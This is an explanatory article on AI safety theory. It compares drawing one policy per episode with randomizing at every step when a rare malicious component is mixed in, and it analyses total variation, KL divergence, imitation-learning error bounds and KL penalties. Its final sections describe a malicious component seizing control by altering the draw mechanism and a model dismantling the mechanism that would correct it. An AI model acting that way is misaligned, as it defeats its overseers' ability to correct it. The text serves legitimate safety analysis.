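# Drawing One Policy per Episode versus Randomizing at Every Step

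## What is the difference between drawing a policy once and randomizing at every step?

An AI system whose behaviour is partly random can either draw one complete policy (a rule for choosing actions in every situation) at the start of a task and follow it to the end, or draw again before every action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over many steps, have distinguished the two since at least 2004. The distinction becomes interesting for AI safety when one of the possible policies is malicious and unlikely to be drawn.

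Suppose an assistant works through tasks of 100 steps each, choosing at random between a benign policy with probability 99% and a malicious policy with probability 1%. The malicious policy does something harmful at every step it controls. If the assistant draws once per task, about 990 of every 1,000 tasks contain no harmful steps, and in the other ten or so every step is harmful. If it draws before every step, tasks contain one harmful step on average. About 37% of tasks contain none, another 37% contain exactly one, 18% contain two and 8% contain three or more.

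Both assistants are expected to take 1,000 harmful steps out of 100,000, so an auditor who looked only at the rate of harmful actions would get 1% for each. The auditor can see the difference by looking at steps from the same task together. The chance that steps 3 and 57 of a task are both harmful is 1% if the assistant draws once per task, and 0.01% if it draws at every step. The number of harmful steps in a task has a mean of 1 in both cases, but its standard deviation is about 10 when the assistant draws once per task and about 1 when it draws at every step.

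### Policies, episodes and the two mixtures

An episode is one complete run of the agent, such as a conversation or a task. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, describe it as a loop with a fixed number of steps, T. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in the episode.

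A policy gives a probability to every action in every situation the agent may meet. For Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, a situation is everything the agent has observed and done so far, while for Li and colleagues it is only the current state and the step number. A deterministic policy picks exactly one action for each situation, so two situations and two actions give four deterministic policies. Brice and colleagues treat every policy, however random, as a mixture of deterministic ones, but this equivalence depends on what the agent remembers.

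A benign policy acts acceptably on every input and is the reference point for safety. The malicious component is a harmful policy with a small weight ε in the mixture. For the assistant above, ε = 0.01.

Li and colleagues give formal definitions of both ways of mixing. Let π¹ and π² be two policies and ρ a weight between 0 and 1. The step mixture, which they write ρπ¹ + (1 − ρ)π², is a policy that at step h, in state s, chooses action a with probability

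$$\rho\,\pi^1_h(a\mid s) + (1-\rho)\,\pi^2_h(a\mid s).$$

The episode mixture, written ρπ¹ ⊕ (1 − ρ)π², picks π¹ with probability ρ and π² with probability 1 − ρ at the beginning of an episode, and plays the chosen policy until the end. It helps to write out what each definition implies for a whole trajectory. The environment contributes the same factor in both cases. The agent's contribution under the step mixture is

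$$\prod_{h=1}^{T}\left[\rho\,\pi^1_h(a_h\mid s_h) + (1-\rho)\,\pi^2_h(a_h\mid s_h)\right],$$

and under the episode mixture it is

$$\rho\prod_{h=1}^{T}\pi^1_h(a_h\mid s_h) + (1-\rho)\prod_{h=1}^{T}\pi^2_h(a_h\mid s_h).$$

The probability of a trajectory is a sum of products if the policy is drawn once, and a product of sums if it is randomized at every step. The two expressions are equal if T = 1. They are also equal if π¹ and π² differ at only one step, because the factors the policies share can then be taken out of the sum. StepMix, one of Li and colleagues' algorithms, mixes two such policies. If the policies differ at two or more steps, the expressions generally give different probabilities to the same trajectory.

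The terms are fairly standard, though usage varies slightly. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) also separates episodic mixtures from step mixtures, but its step mixture may keep a component for several steps before picking another. By that definition, an assistant that redraws every ten steps and one that redraws at every step would both be step mixtures, although the first assistant's harmful actions would come in runs of ten. Here "step mixture" has the narrower sense used by Li and colleagues, with a fresh draw at every step.

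### What an average preserves

People often mix whole policies because a random choice among several can produce the right average behaviour when no single policy does. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a program to learn a task such as driving from an expert's demonstrations. They described behaviour by the long-run averages of certain features, such as how often the car is in the middle lane. Their method produces a series of policies, none of which need match the expert's averages. Choosing between these policies at random can match the averages, or come close, because an agent that follows π¹ with probability λ and π² otherwise has feature averages that are exactly λ times those of π¹ plus (1 − λ) times those of π². Abbeel and Ng specify that the agent makes this choice once, at the start of a trajectory, and not at every step.

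Mixing the same policies by episode or by step can produce different average rewards. Imagine a corridor with a reward two steps to the agent's left and another two steps to its right. One policy always walks left and the other always walks right, so each collects a reward in two steps. An even episode mixture, which picks one policy at the start, also succeeds every time. An even step mixture, which picks again at every step, moves once in each direction in half of all episodes and finishes where it began, so its average reward is half that of either policy.

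The same example shows that the result in the opening case doesn't hold for every malicious policy. The two assistants had equal rates of harmful actions because the malicious policy misbehaved at every step it controlled, whatever had happened before. If it had first needed a few steps to get into a position to do harm, an assistant that redrew its policy at every step would seldom have let it get there, and would have had a lower rate of harmful actions than one that drew its policy once.

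*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), a paper on agents that explore without any reward, also draws a policy only once per episode. It classes the mixture of policies as non-stationary, even though each policy in it is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The mixture lacks this property because the policy drawn at the first step is used at every later step.

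An average over the draw can also hide poor performance by the policy drawn. Li and colleagues wanted a learning agent that tries new behaviour without ever doing much worse than a trusted baseline policy. Their EpsMix algorithm computes lower bounds on the expected reward of a promising new policy and of the baseline. If the new policy's bound is below the required threshold and the baseline's is above it, the algorithm sets ρ, the probability of choosing the new policy, so that the weighted average of the two bounds equals the threshold. It then chooses between the policies with a coin toss weighted by ρ. Suppose the bound is 2.4 for the baseline and 1.4 for the new policy, and the threshold is 2.2. Then ρ is 0.2, so on average one episode in five runs entirely on a policy whose guaranteed reward is well below the threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds for the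 mixture, with the coin toss included, and may fail for the policy that the coin selects.

### Christiano's malicious component

In these papers, an unlucky draw produces a poor score at worst. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered what happens if it produces an adversary. He was looking for ways to build a strong agent out of many calls to a weaker one, and saw that this construction would increase the chance of failure. If a task uses ten copies of an agent, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad, and one bad copy is enough to spoil the result, then the result is bad with a probability of nearly 10%. A few more rounds of the same construction would bring that probability close to 1. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for turning a policy that usually works into one that fails much more rarely. His candidate method was a vote among independently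 drawn agents.

To measure how close an agent is to being safe, Christiano called a distribution A over policies ε-close to benign if some benign distribution lies within a total variation distance of ε from A. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. He suggested picturing such an A as a lottery that yields an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε.

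The picture is fair, at least if a "benign distribution" means one that yields only benign policies. Such a distribution assigns zero probability to non-benign policies, so its distance from A is at least the total probability that A assigns to them. Removing those policies from A and scaling up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives a benign distribution at exactly that distance. The definition therefore means that a single draw from A has at most an ε chance of yielding a non-benign policy.

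Christiano also treated policies and distributions over policies as interchangeable, reasoning that a distribution can be averaged into a single policy. In each situation, the averaged policy's action probabilities are the weighted average of the component policies' probabilities, which is the formula for the step mixture. This substitution is harmless for a single decision, the case Christiano considered before turning to sequences. Over several decisions in a row, however, the averaged policy can behave differently from a policy drawn once from the distribution and followed throughout.

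### Two situations, two actions

The smallest example has two situations, which the agent meets one after the other, and two actions, a and b. A matched draw gives "a in both" or "b in both" with equal probability. A crossed draw gives "a, then b" or "b, then a" with equal probability. Both average to the same policy, a fair coin toss between a and b in each situation, so an agent that follows the averaged policy tosses the coin twice.

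| | a, a | a, b | b, a | b, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched draw | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Crossed draw | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Averaged policy, with a fresh toss each time | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose the situations are two files of one program, and a and b are possible names for a function that one file defines and the other calls. The program always works under the matched draw, never works under the crossed draw, and works half the time under the averaged policy. Under all three, someone who read only one file from each program would find the name a in half of them, so reading more files this way would not show which programs work. If the agent wrote only one of the two files in each episode, nothing would be lost, because there would be no second decision to match.

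Similarly, averaging turns the assistant with the 1% malicious component into a policy with a 1% chance of a harmful action at each step. That probability alone is not enough to determine whether the harmful steps occur in one task or in sixty.

### Benign on every input

Christiano's benign policy has to be benign on all inputs, which distinguishes two kinds of failure that can occur equally often. The assistant in the opening case does something harmful 1% of the time. Another assistant might always use the same policy, one that misbehaves whenever a message contains a certain phrase. If the phrase occurs in 1% of messages, this assistant also does something harmful 1% of the time on ordinary traffic, but by Christiano's definition it is as far from benign as an agent can be. Every draw yields the same policy, and that policy fails on some input, so the smallest ε that satisfies the definition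 is 1, not 0.01.

If a rare malicious policy has just given a harmful answer, drawing a new policy for the same message will very probably produce a good one. Fresh draws don't help with the phrase, because every copy fails on it in the same way, and anyone who discovers it can cause the failure at will. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, security amplification, and proposed measuring it by how hard bad inputs are to find, which he thought more meaningful than how common they are.

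It isn't clear that real systems ever fail in the pure form that the definition describes, with a small chance of being bad on any input and no input that makes the failure likely. It is also unclear what would cause such a defect if nothing triggers it. Christiano expected, but did not show, that trained models would have some probability of behaving malignly on any given input because of their internal randomness. Random and input-triggered failures can also combine, as when a malicious component with a weight of 1% stays inactive until a certain phrase appears.

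An operator who knows only that the malicious component has a weight of 1% cannot tell whether to expect one ruined task in a hundred or a stray harmful action in most tasks. When does this difference matter, and what could she measure besides the average to detect it?

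## Can both be equally close to a benign policy?

The two mixtures can be equally close to a benign policy in their average rate of harmful actions, yet the episode mixture is much closer in total variation distance. Under KL divergence, the other common measure, which mixture is closer depends on which distribution comes first in the comparison.

The assistant from the opening case illustrates all of this, with T = 100, ε = 0.01 and a malicious component that does harm at every step. Assume that its actions don't affect what it observes, so a trajectory is a sequence of 100 acceptable or harmful actions. Assume that the benign policy does harm with probability δ = 0.000001 at each step, independently of the other steps. A strictly benign policy would have δ = 0, but then one of the distances would be infinite for both mixtures.

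| | Episode mixture | Step mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of harmful actions per step | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Total variation distance from the benign policy, over whole trajectories | 1.0% | 63.4% |
| KL divergence from benign to mixture | 0.010 nats | 1.0 nats |
| KL divergence from mixture to benign | 13.8 nats | 8.2 nats |

The rates in the top row are equal because the chance of a harmful action at any given step is ε + (1 − ε)δ, or 1.0001%, for both mixtures.

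### Total variation distance

For distributions over trajectories, the events that total variation distance compares are sets of trajectories, such as all those with at least one harmful action. The episode mixture's distribution is 0.99 times the benign one plus 0.01 times the malicious one. For every event A, therefore,

$$P_{\text{ep}}(A) - P_{\text{ben}}(A) = \varepsilon\,\big[P_{\text{mal}}(A) - P_{\text{ben}}(A)\big].$$

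The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the distance is at most ε, regardless of what the malicious component does or how long the task lasts. The event "all 100 actions are harmful" almost reaches this limit, because its probability is 1% under the mixture and 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ under the benign policy.

For the step mixture, the event to look at is "at least one action is harmful". A task contains no harmful action with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ(1 − δ)ᵀ, or 36.6%, under the step mixture and (1 − δ)ᵀ, or 99.99%, under the benign policy. The difference is

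$$(1-\delta)^T\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big] \approx 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63.4\%.$$

No event has a larger difference in probability between the step mixture and the benign policy than the event that a trajectory contains at least one harmful action. This is because every trajectory with a harmful action is more probable under the step mixture, and the single trajectory without one is less probable.

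Drawing one policy per episode is therefore better on at least one measure. By total variation over trajectories, the episode mixture is about 63 times closer to the benign policy than the step mixture is, even though it risks 100 harmful actions in a row. Total variation depends on how often the agent produces trajectories that the benign policy almost never would, regardless of how many harmful actions each one contains. If tasks had 1,000 steps, the step mixture's distance from the benign policy would rise to 99.9%, while the episode mixture's would stay at 1%.

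Christiano's ε measures the distance between two distributions over policies. If the agent draws one policy per episode, the same ε applies to the distributions over trajectories. If it draws a new policy at every step, it takes the same small risk each time, so a hundred times in a hundred-step episode.

If the loss from a task is always between 0 and L, a total variation distance of ε means that the expected loss under the mixture is at most εL higher than under the benign policy. The worst case moves a probability of ε from trajectories with zero loss to trajectories with loss L. If each harmful action adds a loss of 1, then L is 100, and the limit on the added loss is 1 for the episode mixture and 63.4 for the step mixture. The actual added loss is 1 for both, so the limit is exact for the episode mixture and very loose for the step mixture. Which mixture comes closer to its limit depends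 on how many harmful actions it takes to do damage.

The strength of the guarantee depends on L. If one task under malicious control could cost a company a billion dollars, a distance of 1% allows an expected loss of ten million dollars per task. If nothing limits the damage, a distance of 1% doesn't limit the expected loss either.

### KL divergence in both directions

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of log(P/Q) over trajectories that P generates. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe it as the amount of evidence for P that an observer should expect to collect when P is choosing the actions but the observer doesn't know whether P or Q is. With natural logarithms, this evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds in favor of P by about 2.7.

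The divergence from the benign policy to a mixture is an average over trajectories the benign policy generates, almost all of which contain no harmful action. The episode mixture gives such a trajectory 0.99 times its benign probability, so the divergence is −ln 0.99, or 0.01005 nats. The step mixture multiplies the benign probability by 0.99 at each of the 100 steps, which would give 1.005 nats. The one benign trajectory in 10,000 that contains a harmful action lowers the average to 1.004.

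In the other direction, the mixture generates the trajectories. With probability 1%, the episode mixture produces 100 harmful actions, a sequence to which the benign policy assigns probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. The log-ratio is ln(0.01/10⁻⁶⁰⁰), or about 1,377 nats, which contributes 13.77 to the average. The other 99% of trajectories subtract 0.01, leaving 13.76. For the step mixture, the log-ratio is ln(0.01/0.000001), or 9.21, for a harmful action and −0.01005 for an acceptable one. Weighting these by 1% and 99% gives 0.0822 nats per step, or 8.2 over the task.

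The order reverses because of what each mixture's earlier actions imply about its later ones. The chain rule for KL divergence makes this visible by splitting the total into one term per step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(a_t\mid a_{<t})\,\big\|\,Q(a_t\mid a_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here a₍<ₜ₎ stands for the actions before step t. Each term compares the probabilities the two distributions assign to the next action, given those earlier actions, and averages the result over histories drawn from P.

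| | Step 1 | Each later step, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign to episode mixture | 0.0100 | almost 0 | 0.010 |
| Benign to step mixture | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 1.0 |
| Episode mixture to benign | 0.0822 | 0.1382 | 13.8 |
| Step mixture to benign | 0.0822 | 0.0822 | 8.2 |

At step 1 the two mixtures are the same, since there are no earlier actions to condition on. If the benign policy is acting, its first action is almost certainly acceptable. An acceptable first action nearly rules out the malicious component of the episode mixture, so that mixture's predictions then match the benign policy's for the rest of the task. The step mixture gives a harmful action a 1% chance at every step, so its divergence from the benign policy grows with each step.

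When the mixture acts, its first action has a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, every later action under the episode mixture is almost certain to be harmful too, and each has a log-ratio of ln(1/0.000001), or 13.8. Multiplying this by the 1% chance of such an episode gives 0.138 nats per step. Under the step mixture, a harmful action is never more than 1% likely, so its log-ratio is only 9.2.

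Entropy, a measure of how random a distribution is, leads to the same answer. The divergence from mixture to benign equals the cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability that the benign policy assigns to the mixture's trajectories) minus the mixture's entropy. Because the benign policy acts independently at each step, the cross-entropy depends only on the expected number of harmful actions, and is 13.82 nats for both mixtures. The episode mixture has an entropy of about 0.06 nats, mostly from its one random draw, and the step mixture has about 5.6 nats from a hundred draws. At a fixed rate of harmful actions per step, independent draws give the largest possible entropy and therefore the smallest possible divergence from a benign policy of this kind.

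Making the benign policy even less likely to do harm increases both divergences but hardly changes the gap of about 5.5 nats between them. At δ = 0 both divergences are infinite, so comparing them no longer distinguishes the mixtures.

### Log-loss on benign demonstrations

Developers often train a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions and score it by log-loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to each action. If the demonstrator is benign, a mixture with a malicious component has an expected extra loss equal to the KL divergence from the benign policy to the mixture. For the episode mixture, that is 0.01 nats per demonstration, or 0.0001 per step. After 100 demonstrations, the data are only 2.7 times as likely under the purely benign policy as under the episode mixture, but about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the step mixture.

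Log-loss also doesn't depend on how bad the malicious component is. The episode mixture gives every trajectory at least 0.99 times its benign probability, so its extra loss is at most −ln 0.99, whether the malicious component is rude to customers or deletes their data. If the component misbehaves only on inputs absent from the demonstrations and otherwise copies the benign policy, the mixture's extra loss on those demonstrations is zero.

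Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a related weakness in *The Coverage Principle*. KL divergence is the mean of a log-ratio, so it can hide what happens in the tail. In their example, a data source produces a rare outcome with probability p, and a model is fitted to no more than about 1/p observations. There is a fair chance that the outcome never appears in the sample. The best-fitting model then gives it probability zero, and the divergence from source to model is infinite. A demonstrator who is malicious in 1% of episodes would show no malicious episodes in 100 demonstrations about 37% of the time. A developer with such a sample could not tell this demonstrator from a benign one.

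Chen and colleagues instead measure how often the data source produces a response that is at least N times as probable under the source as under the model. If such responses are rare, drawing about N responses from the model and keeping the best has a good chance of yielding a good one. In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, they found that KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, whereas their measure did not.

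By that measure, both mixtures do well. A harmless trajectory is 1.01 times as probable under the benign policy as under the episode mixture, and 2.7 times as probable as under the step mixture. A good score means the agent can produce benign behaviour within a few attempts. The measure doesn't cover what else the agent produces, which matters because an agent acting in the world often gets only one attempt.

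### Errors that compound

Work on imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy a demonstrator, has long dealt with the difference between being accurate at each step and being accurate over a whole trajectory. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can compound, so that the damage grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound precisely. Suppose a policy π errs with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator π* visits, and the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. The expected total cost J then satisfies

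$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of T arises because the chance of at least one error in T steps can be as high as Tε. The other arises because a single error may lead to states the demonstrator never visited, where the policy may fail at every remaining step.

The bound is tight up to a constant. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program must predict each item of a sequence from the one before. The program is wrong 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, but at test time it sees its own previous prediction, so one mistake leads to others. By their formula, it makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if its errors were independent.

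Errors can compound this way in a step mixture because the benign policy may have to act from a state that a harmful action created. In an episode mixture, the malicious component acts in only 1% of episodes and can add at most 100 to the cost of each, so the expected added cost is at most 1 in any environment. Ross and Bagnell's bound gives nearly the same figure if the state includes the agent's past actions. In the demonstrator's states, the episode mixture then errs 1% of the time at the first step and hardly ever later, so its average error rate is about 0.0001 and T²ε is roughly 1. The step mixture errs 1% of the time at every step, so its bound is 100, the maximum possible cost.

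The bound improves if the demonstrator can recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action adds at most u to the demonstrator's later cost, the total added cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself visits. In the running example, u is 1, and this bound gives the correct figure of 1 for the step mixture as well.

In their method, DAgger, the demonstrator labels states that the learned policy reaches, so the policy can learn to recover. DAgger produces a series of policies, and its guarantee holds for the best of them or for an episode mixture that picks one at random and follows it for all T steps. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, SMILe, produced a step mixture. Ross and colleagues thought this unsatisfactory in practice, because some of the policies are worse than others and the resulting controller may be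 unstable.

The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead treats training with log-loss as fitting a distribution over whole trajectories. It measures the fit by the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy's distribution and the demonstrator's, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities and ranges from 0 to 2. If the demonstrator is deterministic and an episode's total reward lies between 0 and R, the learned policy's expected reward is lower than the demonstrator's by at most 4R times this squared distance. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula, although R may grow with it.

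In the running example, the squared Hellinger distance from the benign policy is 0.010 for the episode mixture and 0.78 for the step mixture. If each acceptable action earns 1 point, R is 100. If we treat the benign policy as deterministic, the bound on lost reward is about 4 points for the episode mixture and over 300 for the step mixture. The second bound is useless because no policy can lose more than 100 points.

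Training data can make the distance small. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give Foster and colleagues' result for a learner that picks the policy with the lowest log-loss from a finite set Π containing the demonstrator's own. With n demonstrations and probability at least 1 − η, the squared Hellinger distance is at most

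$$\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\eta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, this comes to 0.0037. If the benign policy never does harm, the guarantee allows a malicious weight of up to 0.37% in an episode mixture but only 0.0037% in a step mixture. Two learned policies could therefore meet the same guarantee while one takes a hundred times as many harmful actions as the other.

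The result holds only if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when it can't, for instance because the demonstrator uses the full history and the learner sees only the current state. They found that log-loss training may then produce a policy whose squared distance from the demonstrator's is larger than that of the best available policy by a factor that grows with the length of the task.

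Suppose the demonstrations come from the episode mixture and the learner can consider only policies that ignore their own past actions. Log-loss then favours the step mixture, which does harm with probability 1% at each step. Its squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is 0.78, compared with 0.010 for the benign policy, which was also available to the learner. Log-loss penalizes the benign policy heavily because it gives almost no probability to the rare malicious episodes. The learner therefore ends up with a policy that does isolated harm in many episodes instead of repeated harm in a few.

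Changing the training objective helps only partly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective made up of separate losses for each step does worse, in the worst case, by a factor proportional to the task's length. A different estimator avoids this growth but takes too much computation to be practical. They also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can fully eliminate the growth for a simple class of sequence models. The findings also apply to language models, because predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a form of imitation learning.

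Errors can compound even faster when actions are continuous, as in steering a robot arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes as given that learning differently from the same data can't remove this growth in general, so it studies choosing actions in blocks and collecting more varied demonstrations.

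### KL penalties

Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning often penalize it for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence from the trained policy to the reference, the direction in which the step mixture was closer to the benign policy. If the benign policy were the reference, a limit of 10 nats per task would allow the step mixture, at 8.2, and exclude the episode mixture, at 13.8.

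Such a limit is effective against long runs of harm but much weaker against isolated harm. A policy that does harm at all 100 steps has a divergence of 1,382 nats from the benign policy, so a policy limited to 10 nats could behave like that in at most about 0.7% of tasks. But since the benign policy does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, a policy can do so in every task with a divergence of only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. A limit of 10 nats would therefore give little protection against a single irreversible action.

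The two mixtures behave very differently as references if each contains a malicious component with a weight of 1%. Both do harm equally often, but a policy that always follows the malicious component has a divergence of only ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, from the episode mixture over the whole task, compared with 460 nats from the step mixture. After the first harmful action, the episode mixture gives further harmful actions a probability close to 1, so they add almost nothing to the divergence. With the step mixture, each of the 100 harmful actions adds another 4.6 nats.

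Training the reference on benign demonstrations doesn't rule this out, because it makes the divergence small in the opposite direction, from benign to reference. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a trusted policy and a newly trained one can both be close to the reference while the divergence from the new policy to the trusted one is infinite. In the example, the divergence from benign to the episode mixture used as a reference is only 0.01 nats. A trained policy identical to that reference incurs no penalty, but the divergence from that policy to benign is 13.8 nats.

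Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealized imitator that averages over every computable model of the demonstrator, giving more weight to simpler ones. For each model in the average, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs and then predicts reward-seeking actions. Both fit all past data equally well, so that data can't lower the second model's weight relative to the first. A trained policy can wait for the event and then switch to pursuing reward. The resulting divergence from the imitator depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and doesn't increase with the time the policy spends pursuing reward afterwards.

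They also tested whether something similar happens in a real language model. Their agent, built on Mixtral-8x7B, played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. The original Mixtral model was the reference, and the agent had a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, after which the reference model also assigned high probability to continued silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently.

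Lengthening the conversations while keeping the same total divergence budget did not make the agent behave more normally. Although the average divergence per token was lower, the agent sent empty messages about as often as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over an episode. A silent teacher is a mild failure, and they acknowledge that their models were too weak to test the full theory, in particular its claim that reward-seeking strategies are simple. The experiment does support their point that a policy can make a lasting change in behaviour while adding to the total divergence only once.

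Cohen and colleagues think limiting total variation instead would be worse. They prove that a reward-maximizing policy under such a limit raises the probability only of the actions that maximize reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of 1%, the policy could act much like an episode mixture that pursues reward without restraint in one episode out of a hundred. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that whatever is impossible under the reference stays impossible. They would keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with a cautious imitator that asks for help when unsure, based on one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022).

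A KL penalty also limits rare behaviour less than common behaviour. An episode mixture with a malicious weight of 0.01% has a divergence of only 0.14 nats from benign. If the reward function mistakenly gives some rare trajectory an enormous score, a policy can greatly raise its average reward by producing that trajectory very occasionally. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that larger errors become rarer only slowly, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. When the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty can make the policy more useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

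## Which of the two is more dangerous?

Which mixture is more dangerous depends on how many harmful actions it takes to cause the harm. For the assistant from the opening case, the step mixture is more dangerous if four or fewer are enough, and the episode mixture is more dangerous if it takes five or more.

### Counting harmful actions

Suppose a harm occurs whenever a task contains at least m harmful actions, at any steps. Under the episode mixture, a malicious draw produces 100 harmful actions and a benign draw produces none, so the chance of the harm is ε for every m up to T. Under the step mixture, the chance is that of at least m successes in T independent trials:

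$$\sum_{k=m}^{T}\binom{T}{k}\,\varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{T-k}.$$

| Harmful actions required | Episode mixture | Step mixture, at any steps | Step mixture, at consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 1% | 26.4% | 0.98% |
| 3 | 1% | 7.9% | 0.0097% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.8% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.34% | 0.000001% |

The step mixture's chances fall quickly after that. It produces ten or more harmful actions in about one task in 13 million, compared with one in a hundred for the episode mixture.

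The last column applies to harms that require consecutive harmful actions, for instance because the benign policy would repair or report the damage at its next turn. A run of m actions can start at T − m + 1 places, so the chance of such a run is roughly (T − m + 1)εᵐ. Two in a row are almost exactly as likely as drawing the malicious policy under the episode mixture, and three in a row are about a hundred times less likely. For these harms, the episode mixture therefore becomes the more dangerous of the two once two actions are needed rather than one.

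The crossover also depends on the length of the task and the weight of the malicious component. In tasks of 1,000 steps, the step mixture would take ten harmful actions on average, and the episode mixture would be the greater danger only for harms that require 19 or more. If one draw governed a whole deployment, T would count every step of the deployment. As the malicious component becomes rarer, the episode mixture becomes the greater danger for harms that require fewer harmful actions. With 100 steps and a weight of 0.01%, it is the greater danger at two harmful actions, with a chance of 0.01% against 0.005%. When Tε is small, the step mixture's chance of two or more harmful actions is about T²ε²/2, which is less than ε once ε is below 2/T².

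The mean number of harmful actions, Tε, contains none of this information, but the variance does. If the correlation between the outcomes of any two steps is c, the variance of the number of harmful actions is

$$T\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\big[1+(T-1)\,c\big].$$

The value of c is 0 for the step mixture and 1 for the episode mixture, so the episode mixture's variance is T times as large. This is why the standard deviations in the opening case were about 1 and about 10.

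An assistant between these extremes can be more dangerous than either. Suppose it redraws its policy every ten steps, so a task has ten blocks. The chance that at least one block is malicious is 9.6%, and a malicious block contains ten harmful actions in a row. For any harm that takes between three and ten harmful actions, this assistant is worse than both mixtures. Harms that take eleven to twenty actions require at least two malicious blocks, which occur in 0.43% of tasks. Malicious control seems to be most dangerous when it lasts just long enough to do the damage, because longer spells at the same average rate are rarer.

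Many harms have no threshold and grow with the number of harmful actions. If every harmful action adds the same loss, the two mixtures have the same expected loss. If each one adds more than the one before, the episode mixture is worse. For example, if the loss is the square of the number of harmful actions, the expected loss is 100 for the episode mixture and 1.99 for the step mixture. If each one adds less than the one before, as when an assistant repeatedly leaks the same secret, the step mixture is worse. The last two results hold for every loss that grows in these ways, because the episode mixture always produces one of the two extremes, 0 or 100 harmful actions.

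### When one action is enough

Some actions do irreversible damage in a single step, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a password, and the 99 benign steps around them can't undo it. The step mixture would take such an action in about 634 of every 1,000 tasks, and the episode mixture in about ten. To bring the step mixture down to ten, a developer would have to reduce the malicious component's weight from 1% to 0.01%.

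An action that secures control over later steps is worse still. If the malicious component uses the first step it gets to alter the program that makes the draws, so that every later draw is malicious too, it has taken over by step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over the 100 steps gives an average of 37 harmful actions per task. The episode mixture still averages one, because its malicious component, when drawn, already controls the whole task, so the two assistants no longer have the same average rate of harm. If control outlasts the task, both assistants will eventually be taken over, but the step mixture much sooner. After ten tasks, the chance of a takeover is 9.6% for the episode mixture and over 99.99% for the step mixture.

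Christiano was concerned about failures of this kind and discussed them in 2018 with several readers under *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), an account of his plan to build capable AI assistants out of weaker ones. He thought developers could deal with most errors on unfamiliar inputs by retraining, if they could tolerate a few failures along the way. The hard case was a model that would rarely fail, but when it did, would dismantle the mechanism that would have corrected it.

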